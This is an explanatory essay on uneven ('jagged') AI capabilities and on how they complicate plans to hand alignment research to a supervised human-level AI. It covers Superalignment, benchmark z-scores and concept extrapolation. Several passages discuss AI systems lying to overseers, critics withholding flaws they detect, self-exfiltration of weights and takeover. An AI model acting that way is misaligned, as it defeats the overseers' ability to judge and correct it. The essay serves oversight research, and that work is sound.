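# Jagged AI capabilities and superhuman skill in narrow domains before human-level AI

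## The plan to hand alignment research to human-level AI, and the problem of uneven skills

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. One influential plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, is to first build a system about as good as a human researcher, which people can still supervise, and have it work out how to align its successors. Existing systems, however, do some things better than experts and fail at others that most people find easy, a pattern researchers call a jagged capability profile. A system with this profile may surpass its supervisors in areas such as chemistry or persuasion well before it can do alignment research. The supervisors would then have to judge behavior they do not understand while the plan still relies on their judgment.

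### Training on human judgment

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) includes in human intent both what people explicitly ask for and what they implicitly expect, such as answers that are truthful, fair and safe. Nobody has managed to write all of this down as a rule a computer could apply, so developers teach much of it through people's judgments of examples.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer starts with a language model trained to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the internet. People compare the model's answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This works well for the labor and computing power it requires. OpenAI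 reported that people preferred InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, to a model 100 times larger without the extra training. That training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

The procedure depends on the overseer, the person or group who uses whatever tools they have to judge an AI system's behavior and correct it. If the overseer prefers a wrong answer that sounds right, the reward model learns that preference and the language model learns to sound right. OpenAI called this a "fundamental limitation" of the method. People could evaluate most of what 2022 models did, but the company expected later models to take on work that people would struggle to check, such as finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper.

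### OpenAI's 2023 plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, head of alignment. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date. The team's first goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does alignment research at about the level of human experts. OpenAI would then run many copies of it to align superintelligence in steps. The handoff in such a plan is the point at which people let AI systems do nearly all the work of aligning their successors.

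That July, Filan questioned Leike about the plan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Leike did not claim to know how to align a superintelligence, and he guessed that a real solution would look quite different from current methods. He expected the first automated researchers to work out how to align a better version of themselves, which would do the same for the version after it, rather than attack the whole problem directly. People would only have to align a system roughly as smart as they are, a much easier problem. Leike wanted the automated researcher mostly finished after three years. He put the chance that some version of the plan would succeed at 85%. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that stood at 15%, but that was for success within the four years, which Leike thought could be a much harder question.

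To get a trustworthy first researcher, the team meant to rely heavily on scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone. Leike's simplest example was computer code. People are bad at spotting bugs, but if a second model writes a critique that points to one, a person can usually confirm it. The team was betting that evaluating work is easier than producing it in alignment research, as it is in most things. Leike's comparison was that choosing a good smartphone is much easier than making one. In OpenAI's earlier experiments on summaries, critiques from a model had raised the number of flaws people found by 50% on average, which was some evidence for the approach.

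A critic model might still fail to report flaws it can detect, and Leike described a way to measure this. Researchers plant subtle flaws in good answers. They train one copy of the model only to tell the flawed versions from the originals, and they have another copy write critiques. If the first copy detects many flaws that the critiques leave out, the overseer is missing information that the model has.

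Filan still worried that people might reward AI critics for critiques that merely sound good, then use those critics to train the next system, drifting further toward plausibility with each round. Leike agreed that the concern was valid and said it was one of the main things to test by experiment, for instance by deliberately training a deceptive model and checking whether assisted overseers catch it. He also described a preliminary trial that had gone badly. The team had asked people who could not program to find problems in code with AI assistance, and they "didn't even know how to ask the right questions". Leike concluded that overseers need some overlap with the domain they are judging. The trial was small and reported only informally, but it is directly relevant to what happens when a system moves into fields its overseers do not know.

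The team also planned to study generalization, hoping to understand and then control how a model extends what it learns on tasks people can supervise to tasks they cannot. For validation, the team would search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the network. Leike wanted to keep these checks out of training, because a system trained to pass a test gives little independent evidence by passing it. Finally, the team would stress-test its methods by building models with a harmless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, and checking whether the methods exposed them.

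The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the work who said the team never received anything close to the promised computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. So the team's end doesn't show whether the plan works, and others have continued it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that building an automated AI researcher and working with it on alignment is part of the company's most urgent goal. Researchers at Anthropic have tried using AI agents as automated researchers to train failures such as deception out of models, and Leike (2026), who now works there, restated the plan in *Alignment is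 not solved*.

### What if it is superhuman at some tasks?

Early in the interview, Filan questioned the phrase "human-level", pointing out that most AI systems are not exactly human-level at anything. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had more factual knowledge than any person could have, but was worse at arithmetic than a person with pen and paper. Filan asked whether it would be a problem or "just so much the better" if the automated researcher turned out to be "really superhuman at some" of the tasks of alignment research.

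Leike had already acknowledged that AI's skills differ from people's, so he pictured researchers handing over individual tasks rather than whole jobs. They would hand over each kind of task as AI became good at it and spend their own time on the rest. The gains would come late in this process, because researchers who still do 1% of the work by hand can multiply their output by at most about 100.

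Leike judged superhuman skills by the risk they pose. He said a system that knows a great many facts "isn't particularly scary", and that the concern is whether a system that does most of the research, more of it than anyone can read, would lie to people or use the opportunity to take over. One ability this would require is telling coherent lies, or pretending to hold one belief or goal while acting on another. Another is self-exfiltration, in which a model breaks through security, gets access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and copies them elsewhere, or persuades an engineer to copy them. Leike said developers can measure these abilities and compare them with how much the same model helps with alignment research, in the hope of getting a model that is very useful before it is very dangerous.

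Filan then raised a standard criticism, that an automated alignment researcher has to be clever, creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI goes wrong. That combination may itself be dangerous, and if people can already align such a system, it is unclear what problems remain for it to solve. Leike replied that the order in which models gain skills as they grow is an empirical question. He also thought the system would not need long-term goals, because researchers could give it small, well-defined tasks and assemble the results. OpenAI had been less confident a year earlier. Its 2022 account of the approach listed, as one limitation, that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned.

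Some of the evidence since then about which skills arrive first is unwelcome. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that models were becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, while OpenAI had yet to build the automated researcher. Hacking is close to one of the abilities Leike wanted to see lag behind, though hacking in general is not the same as a model stealing its own weights from a well-guarded company.

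Leike also left part of Filan's question open. He discussed what a superhuman system might do to its overseers but said little about whether they could tell good behavior from bad. An entirely honest system that isn't trying to escape might still propose a medical treatment that its overseers can't assess. Their approval would then be close to a guess, and training on it would teach the system to produce whatever they tend to approve. Leike recognized this difficulty elsewhere in the conversation. He expected human feedback to stop working because it depends on people understanding in detail what the system is doing, and he worried that even alignment researchers disagree too much to supply reliable labels in their own field.

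The best reply on Leike's behalf is that overseers need to judge only alignment research. OpenAI said in 2022 that it needed only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains, and Leike added in 2026 that alignment researchers can follow such work because it is their own specialty. If nobody asks the automated researcher about chemistry, its overseers don't need to judge its chemistry. But the likely candidates for the job are general models, and their developers are working on other domains too. Pachocki, for example, describes a deep investment in ChatGPT's health information alongside the work on automated research, so somebody already has to decide what a good answer about health is.

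### Where "jagged" comes from

The word "jagged" entered the discussion of AI through a study of office work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, using GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. It first circulated as a working paper in September 2023. The model and the numbers are now out of date, but the experiment's design is still instructive.

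About half of the consultants did 18 tasks on inventing and marketing a new shoe, which the researchers had chosen to be within GPT-4's abilities. Those with access to the model completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders scored their answers 5.7 to 5.9 out of ten on average, compared with 4.4 for consultants without access.

The other half received a business case outside the frontier. They had to identify which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts. The gap between the two AI groups may be due to chance. Graders who did not know the correct answer found the AI users' arguments more coherent, even when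 their answers were wrong.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues used only one task outside the frontier, and they had built and pretested it so that GPT-4 would struggle. The experiment therefore cannot show how common such tasks were. It does show that experts working in their own field, with their bonuses partly at stake, often failed to notice when the model had misled them. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the failure to over-reliance on the model's output rather than ignorance of the task. The consultants misjudged the model even though they were better than it at this task, and an overseer whose system is more capable than they are starts from a worse position.

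Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" a little later, in a July 2024 post, to describe the odd fact that leading models could solve complex mathematical problems yet wrongly answer which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase* that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, pointed to the "jagged frontier" within three minutes, and that Karpathy conceded he might have come across that phrase before.

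Karpathy also contrasted jagged AI skills with human ones. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. Someone who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always do simple arithmetic, so an examiner can learn a good deal from a few questions. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* also says that one human skill often predicts similar skills, while an AI skill does not.

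Examples of AI weaknesses go out of date quickly, but AI performance has so far remained uneven. Arithmetic was the standard example of a weakness when Filan and Leike spoke in 2023. Two years later, leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), which still describes AI performance as "jagged".

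### The argument against waiting

Some of the hardest problems in alignment concern concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept learned in familiar cases to cases where its usual marks come apart or no longer apply. People learned what informed consent is, for instance, with doctors whose explanations a patient could roughly follow. It is much less clear what it would amount to with an adviser whose reasons neither patient nor doctor can follow. The plan offers a way to postpone such questions, and jagged skills suggest an argument against postponing all of them:

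1. Problems of concept extrapolation can wait until a human-level AI, under human supervision, takes them over.
2. This requires that overseers can judge the system's behavior until then.
3. Real systems pass their overseers in some domains first.
4. Some of those domains raise questions that the overseers' concepts do not settle.
5. So some extrapolation problems come before the handoff.

Premise 1 is the hope behind the plan, and the conclusion is that this hope cannot hold without exceptions. It is a bet on a research strategy, and it is partly empirical because it depends on which skills AI systems acquire first. Premise 2 follows largely from how training on human judgment works, though a defender of the plan can object that overseers only need to judge alignment research. Premise 3 is empirical, and researchers can test it one domain at a time by comparing systems with the people who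 supervise them. Premise 4 is only partly empirical. Researchers can observe what a system does in a domain, but they also need argument to decide whether existing concepts settle how to judge it.

Premises 3 and 4 also have to be true of the same domain, which is a harder condition to meet than it looks. OpenAI's 2022 account mentions move 37, a famously creative play by the Go program AlphaGo. Overseers can correctly reward a program that plays Go far better than they do, even if they don't understand its moves, because it is clear what counts as winning. Persuasion is different, because an overseer would have to say where legitimate argument ends and manipulation begins, possibly after the system's arguments have already had their effect. Even then, a developer who could keep the system out of such domains until after the handoff would lose little of the original plan.

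## How uneven skills are measured against humans, and why they arise

Researchers need a common scale for very different skills before they can say that an AI system has surpassed its overseers at chemistry but not at planning. Raw scores don't provide one, because 75% can be excellent on one test and poor on another. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes rating each skill by how far the system performs above or below people on the same test.

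### The jaggedness profile and index

For each skill, the method takes the model's score, x, subtracts the average human score, μ, and divides the result by σ, the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how widely they spread. This gives a z-score. A model with a z-score of +1 is one standard deviation above the human average, and if people's scores follow a bell curve, it does better than about 84% of them. A few enormous scores could swamp the rest, so Morris and colleagues clip every z-score at a limit C, for example 3:

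z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

These clipped scores make up the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is their standard deviation across the N skills in the profile, where m is their mean:

J = √( Σ (z′ − m)² / N )

An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, at every skill.

Morris and colleagues compared two of Google's models with people on two tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, people averaged 6.24 points out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which gives it a z-score of (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%.

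| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Mean | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the method, and with only two skills the index is half the distance between them. But the example shows why an overseer shouldn't rely on the index. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the weaker skill improved faster, which Morris and colleagues describe as the model becoming smoother. Over the same period, Gemini 3 Pro moved further ahead of people in mathematics and overtook the average person on the puzzles. A system far beyond people at everything could have an index of 0, because the index measures only the differences between skills.

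The profile is more useful, but clipping removes some of the information an overseer most needs. If z-scores are clipped at 3, a model slightly better than nearly everyone gets the same score as a model far beyond any person. Morris and colleagues concede that the ceiling is "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest tying it to something meaningful, such as the 99.9th percentile of human performance. That helps when comparing whole profiles, but it still hides differences above the ceiling. The test can also impose an even lower ceiling. A perfect 15 on AIME 2025 gives a z-score of only 2.5, so no model could show a larger lead there. Publishing unclipped scores, on tests hard enough that models don't reach the maximum, would fix most of these problems.

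Equal steps on any such scale may not be equal gains in capability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small increase in a benchmark score can be a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Dividing by the spread of human scores gives a step some meaning, since it roughly fixes the model's rank among people. Above the best person there are no more ranks to gain, so a z-score of 6 does not mean twice as superhuman as 3.

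### An invented example

The plan described earlier depends on when AI gains each skill, which a single profile cannot show. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has the five scores below, and that every score has always risen by 1 point a year and will keep doing so.

| Skill | Score now | Reaches the human average | Score in 2.5 years | The same, clipped at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +2.5 | 2.5 years ago | +5.0 | +3.0 |
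| Chemistry | +1.5 | 1.5 years ago | +4.0 | +3.0 |
| Persuasion | +1.0 | 1 year ago | +3.5 | +3.0 |
| Long-term planning | −2.5 | in 2.5 years | 0 | 0 |
| Visual reasoning | −2.5 | in 2.5 years | 0 | 0 |

The system's mean score is now 0, which is exactly human level, although none of its five skills is at that level. Its index is about 2.1. Its coding skill passed the human average 2.5 years ago, and its planning skill will reach the average 2.5 years from now, five years after coding did. If automated alignment research needs human-level planning, people must supervise the system for all five years, and for three and a half of them it is more persuasive than the average person.

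The length of the interval is the gap between the strongest skill and the weakest one the handoff requires, divided by the speed of progress. If everything improved twice as fast, the interval would shrink to two and a half years. It would also shrink if developers concentrated on planning. If alignment research needed no visual reasoning, that skill could lag for decades without delaying the handoff.

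By the time planning reaches the human average, the clipped index will have fallen from 2.1 to about 1.5. Clipping the three strong skills causes the entire drop, since the real distances between the skills will not have changed.

Progress is never this regular, and the objection about scales applies directly to the assumption of equal yearly steps. The example shows how these quantities depend on one another, but the actual interval could be much shorter or longer.

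### Better than which people?

Whether a system counts as superhuman also depends on which humans it is compared with. In the invented example, suppose that expert chemists score 2 points above the average adult. Measured against them, the system's chemistry score drops from +1.5 to −0.5, which puts it half a year short of the experts rather than a year and a half past the average adult. The Gemini example also mixes baselines, because the AIME average comes from students who had to qualify for the contest, while the ARC-AGI-1 average comes from a much less selected group.

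General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* shows how much the choice of human comparison group can matter. The lab used scores on technical and scientific benchmarks to place AI models and groups of people on one scale. Average people came out at 0.55, well-educated people from other fields at 1.54, experts in the field at 2.54, committees of experts at 2.97, and top performers, such as elite mathematicians, at 4.53. The lab estimated that AI passed average people in December 2022 and experts in May 2025, and projected from the trend that it would pass top performers in October 2027. The same test results can therefore give dates for superhuman AI that are almost five years apart, depending on the comparison group.

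The dates are rough. Most human groups had only two to four data points, and on one mathematics benchmark the "skilled generalist" was a single computer science student. The strongest model in the data was GPT-5, several generations behind the current ones. The lab also left out eight of its 38 benchmarks because they were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, so the ranking covers little of what AI does badly. When the lab put them back, average people appeared more capable than experts, mostly because the two groups had taken different tests.

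Even expert performance isn't a fixed standard. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 69.7% in one study and 81.2% in another. A model that scored 75% would count as superhuman against the first group but not the second.

For oversight, the most important comparison is between the system and the people who judge it, using their tools and the time they have. The average adult is the wrong comparison unless the developer hires average adults as judges. The best expert alive is a better guide to what human judgment can achieve, but that person has limited time and probably works somewhere else. A second useful comparison is with the best team the developer could assemble. If the system is better than the usual raters but not that team, the developer can fix oversight by spending more, but money alone won't help if the system is better than both.

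Such a team can use AI tools too, so it becomes more capable as AI improves. Morris and colleagues compare models with unaided people but acknowledge that tools could substantially change the results for both. Time matters as much, because a committee that needs a week to examine what a system produces in an hour can judge only a sample of its work.

If Leike's team was right that work is easier to judge than to produce, people may still be able to supervise a narrowly superhuman system, one that beats the relevant experts in its domain. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the system's work, as in Leike's test of critics.

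### Why AI skills are uneven

Training data is the easiest cause to demonstrate, because researchers can control it completely in a small model. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small network of the kind behind ChatGPT to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The network learned by imitating a million solutions to randomly scrambled boards, then solved 99.9% of new random boards. It had not just memorized the answers, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

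Bhatia then gave the network a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random examples would probably include none, and boards that are easy for a child were extremely unfamiliar to the network. A large commercial model has far more varied data, but this is a clear example of a system doing better on hard problems than on easy ones, the reverse of a human learner.

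Similar habits appear in image-generation products, which often draw clocks at 10:10, the time shown in nearly all watch advertisements. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) asked 52 image models to draw three clocks without naming a time. In 67% of the images, all three showed 10:10. When the prompt gave three other times in digits, 20 current models got every clock right in only 34% of images. Adding a drawn reference dial raised this to 75%. The pattern fits the advertisements well, but Cazzaniga could not test the cause directly without access to the models' training data.

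Training with verifiable rewards can improve some skills much further than the original data would. A developer gives the model problems whose answers can be checked automatically, for example by running a program's tests or comparing the output with a known answer. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful patterns more likely. This can repeat millions of times without a person reading anything. On fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion of success, training depends on slower and less reliable human judgments. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that this difference may increase jaggedness, since models improve at whatever the checks measure, but they leave the hypothesis for others to test.

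Training on text from many fields also gives models an advantage. GPQA covers biology, physics and chemistry, and one model answers all the questions, while each human expert answers only those in their own field. R&D World, summarizing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that the best model scored 93% in 2025, compared with 81.2% for the experts. But on PaperArena, which is closer to actual research work, the best system scored 38.8% that year, compared with 83.5% for PhD experts.

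Speed and copying change the comparison with humans even when a model is no better than a person at any single step. A developer who has trained one model that programs well can run a thousand copies of it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents around the clock for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop. The agents wrote faster than anyone could read, and if all of them worked throughout, they did about 22 years of uninterrupted labor.

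A long-standing weakness of models is their lack of lasting memory. A new employee learns from mistakes, but a model's weights normally stay the same as people use it. In his newsletter post *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing), Ethan Mollick, who worked on the consultant study, considers this a major source of jaggedness. A model may be superhuman at many steps of a job and still struggle with the whole job because it can't learn permanently from doing it.

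Some of the best evidence about memory comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning between steps and summarized old material instead of cutting it off.

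Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, showed the same effect. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which let it carry forward notes, and 99.9% on an adapted setup that preserved its reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model still scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none. Preserving what it had already worked out improved its score more than additional reasoning effort did. But this is memory within one task, and it doesn't show whether models can learn over months as an employee does.

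Perception is another persistent weakness. Morris and colleagues connect it to Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that high-level reasoning takes little computation compared with perception. People see so effortlessly that they underestimate the difficulty. The Russian-language article *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) describes a benchmark of 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a car will fit through a gap or who holds unspoken authority in a room. People answered 93.1% correctly and GPT-6 Astra 53.6%. Of more than 8,500 wrong answers from 25 models, 94% came from failures to notice or interpret what was visible and 5% from faulty logic. Letting the models reason for longer didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

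These causes affect which skills become strongest. Verifiable rewards mostly help models pull ahead in domains where an automatic check can also help the overseer. But reading and copying work just as well in domains without such a check, so overseers can't assume the strongest skills will also be the easiest to verify.

### Will the unevenness disappear?

Many people expect AI's weak skills to catch up with human ability. Mollick describes a drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which human ability stays roughly fixed while AI's grows, until even its weak skills are better than ours. Morris and colleagues think jaggedness will probably last, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself any skill it lacks.

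Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories.

Researchers can also use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one such combination accounts for about half the variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. In people, the equivalent combination, often taken as a measure of general intelligence, typically accounts for 40 to 60%.

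This can be reconciled with Karpathy's remark that human skills are highly correlated and AI skills are not. Part of the explanation is that newer models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years shows high correlations almost automatically, as Epoch AI warns about its own figures. The more basic reason is that factor analysis compares models with one another, so a strong general factor does not show where the human level lies on each test. If the invented system above came out in a new version every year, its five skills would rise in perfect step, every correlation would be 1, and a single factor would explain all of the variation. Compared with people, the system would still be as uneven as before.

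The general factor in AI performance gives some reason to expect weak skills to keep rising, depending on why it exists. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives performance everywhere, from a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many separate skills at once. Its data slightly favors the contingent view. The second-largest pattern in the data was "Claudiness", a tendency to be good at working as an agent but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches Anthropic's known focus on coding. Developers would have some control over the order in which skills arrive in a contingent world, but little in a deep one. With that control, they could try to reach human-level alignment research before superhuman persuasion.

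Krakauer found tentative evidence that models are becoming more specialized. On four benchmarks, the general factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer says the data cannot confirm the change.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI notes that the scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and that a highly specialized model can score low despite being excellent in its field. A single overall score can also hide differences between general models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167. A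 model can also lead the index without matching people at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the top two on the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

But individual weaknesses can vanish quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, people could solve all 135 of its environments, and every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the scoring is harsh. It divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed and squares the result, so a model that takes ten times as many actions scores 1%. That person is the second-best of ten first-time players.

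By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. High scores have also come from outside the largest companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the benchmark's open competition scored 72.56% with a system that runs offline.

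François Chollet, who created the benchmark, objects to tools built specially for it but accepts general settings that any customer can use. For oversight, the adapted result seems more relevant, because overseers have to deal with the system people run, including its memory. The score is also capped at the human level, so, like a clipped z-score, it hides how far a system exceeds that level. ARC Prize found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Still, these are closed games with fixed rules, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the organizers' caution that mastering them does not prove general intelligence.

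Clock reading has improved more slowly. In September 2025, the best model on ClockBench read 13.3% of analog clocks correctly, with a median error of one hour. Five people read 89.1% correctly, with a median error of three minutes. Stanford HAI (2026) reported 50.1% for the best model in its AI Index, and compared this with AI's olympiad gold in mathematics. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7%, compared with 90.7% for people, according to *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026). Illingworth argues that the gap began to close once clock reading became a benchmark, because a clock face has a right answer and anyone can generate unlimited labeled examples.

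Mollick describes this as a general pattern in which companies look for the weakness that is holding everything else back and work on it until they fix it, as they did with mathematics. But new weaknesses keep turning up. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. All nine steered it perfectly through a warehouse, and GPT-6.2 Astra could play a toy piano, but none of them got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine. People look for tests that models fail, as Epoch AI points out, so continuing to find them is only weak evidence that AI as a whole is as uneven as before.

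The evidence therefore fits a pattern in which particular weaknesses often last months or a few years, while the strengths also keep improving. AI may well end up ahead of people at everything. Even so, a temporary gap in a domain where it matters is enough to support the argument against waiting. In the invented example, every weakness disappears on schedule, but the overseers still have to get through five years.

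The gaps are also changing. In November 2026, Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2 on a wide range of work and, in One Useful Thing, called it "almost" artificial general intelligence. He defined that as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He also called the model "Jagged AGI", but simple errors and invented facts were no longer the main unevenness he saw. With less than an hour of his time, it produced a clever study of company registration fees, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model had answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing.

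Mollick asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It first built an accurate but joyless website, and after he complained, it built a children's game with bells to ring. Each problem took minutes to fix, but the model noticed none of them on its own. Mollick found it hard to tell whether the model had poor taste, different taste, or too little guidance about what he wanted. A z-score wouldn't have settled this, because someone would first have to decide what counts as a good answer.

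## When superhuman skill outruns human concepts

People usually decide what counts as a good answer by comparing it with cases they already know. This works even for loosely defined concepts, as long as the features of familiar cases occur together. Before the twentieth century, doctors could define death as the heart stopping, because the person also became permanently unresponsive and the brain began to decay. It made no difference which of these events the word referred to. Later, surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient walking soon afterwards. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, imagine a police AI that learned the old definition and arrests heart-transplant surgeons.

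Franklin and colleagues call this kind of breakdown model splintering. Features that used to occur together no longer do, so the concept no longer determines what to do. Concept extrapolation tries to repair the concept while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Doctors did this when they adopted the concept of brain death, and they would have to do it again if anyone learned to rebuild a damaged brain. Franklin and colleagues think any concept outside mathematics can splinter, because it refers to a collection of correlated features rather than to anything more fundamental.

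### Two rules that fit the same photographs

The same difficulty arises with a simple image classifier. Suppose a developer wants a program that tells huskies from lions, and has photographs of huskies on snow and lions on dry grass.

1. The developer labels each photograph "husky" or "lion", and training adjusts the program until it gives the right label every time.
2. Two different rules would achieve this. One depends on the animal and the other on the color of the ground. Neither makes any errors, so the training score can't separate them.
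3. Training tends to find the simpler rule, and telling white from yellow is simpler than recognizing a muzzle or a mane.
4. The program then receives a photograph of a husky on dry grass. The animal rule gives "husky" and the ground rule gives "lion".

The labeled photographs don't show which rule the developer meant, because the rules give the same answer for every one of them. Franklin and colleagues illustrate the same problem with the example of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. They also mention a real program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in medical images. It was detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so it was useless for finding patients who still needed treatment.

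Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote that paper, wants a program to detect when features that used to occur together start to vary separately, and to generate the competing rules itself. He explained how in a 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In his example, each image shows one digit above another, with two zeros labeled "zero" and two ones labeled "one". A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could rely on any curve or edge in either, so hundreds of rules fit the labels. Unlabeled images can narrow these down. If some show a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits evidently vary separately, and the program should treat them as the two candidates. If the images instead split digits down the middle, other candidates matter.

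A person can then choose between a few rules, and one question is enough for the huskies. This takes little effort as long as the overseer can see the difference and knows which answer they want.

Some concepts have several legitimate successors. Temperature began as a word for how hot or cold a day feels. Physics turned it into an exact quantity that relates energy to entropy, while the feeling of heat became a subject for neuroscience. Armstrong regards both as direct successors of the old concept. When the concept is a value and its successors conflict, he suggests combining them cautiously, for example by scoring each plan under every successor and adding the logarithms of the scores. Suppose one plan scores 100 under one reading of human welfare and 1 under another, while a second plan scores 50 under both. Adding the scores favors the first plan, 101 to 100. Adding their base-10 logarithms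 favors the second, 3.4 to 2, because logarithms penalize very low scores heavily. Armstrong calls this a placeholder, not a full method, and it breaks down when two readings are exact opposites, since they agree on nothing.

### An exact measure of side effects

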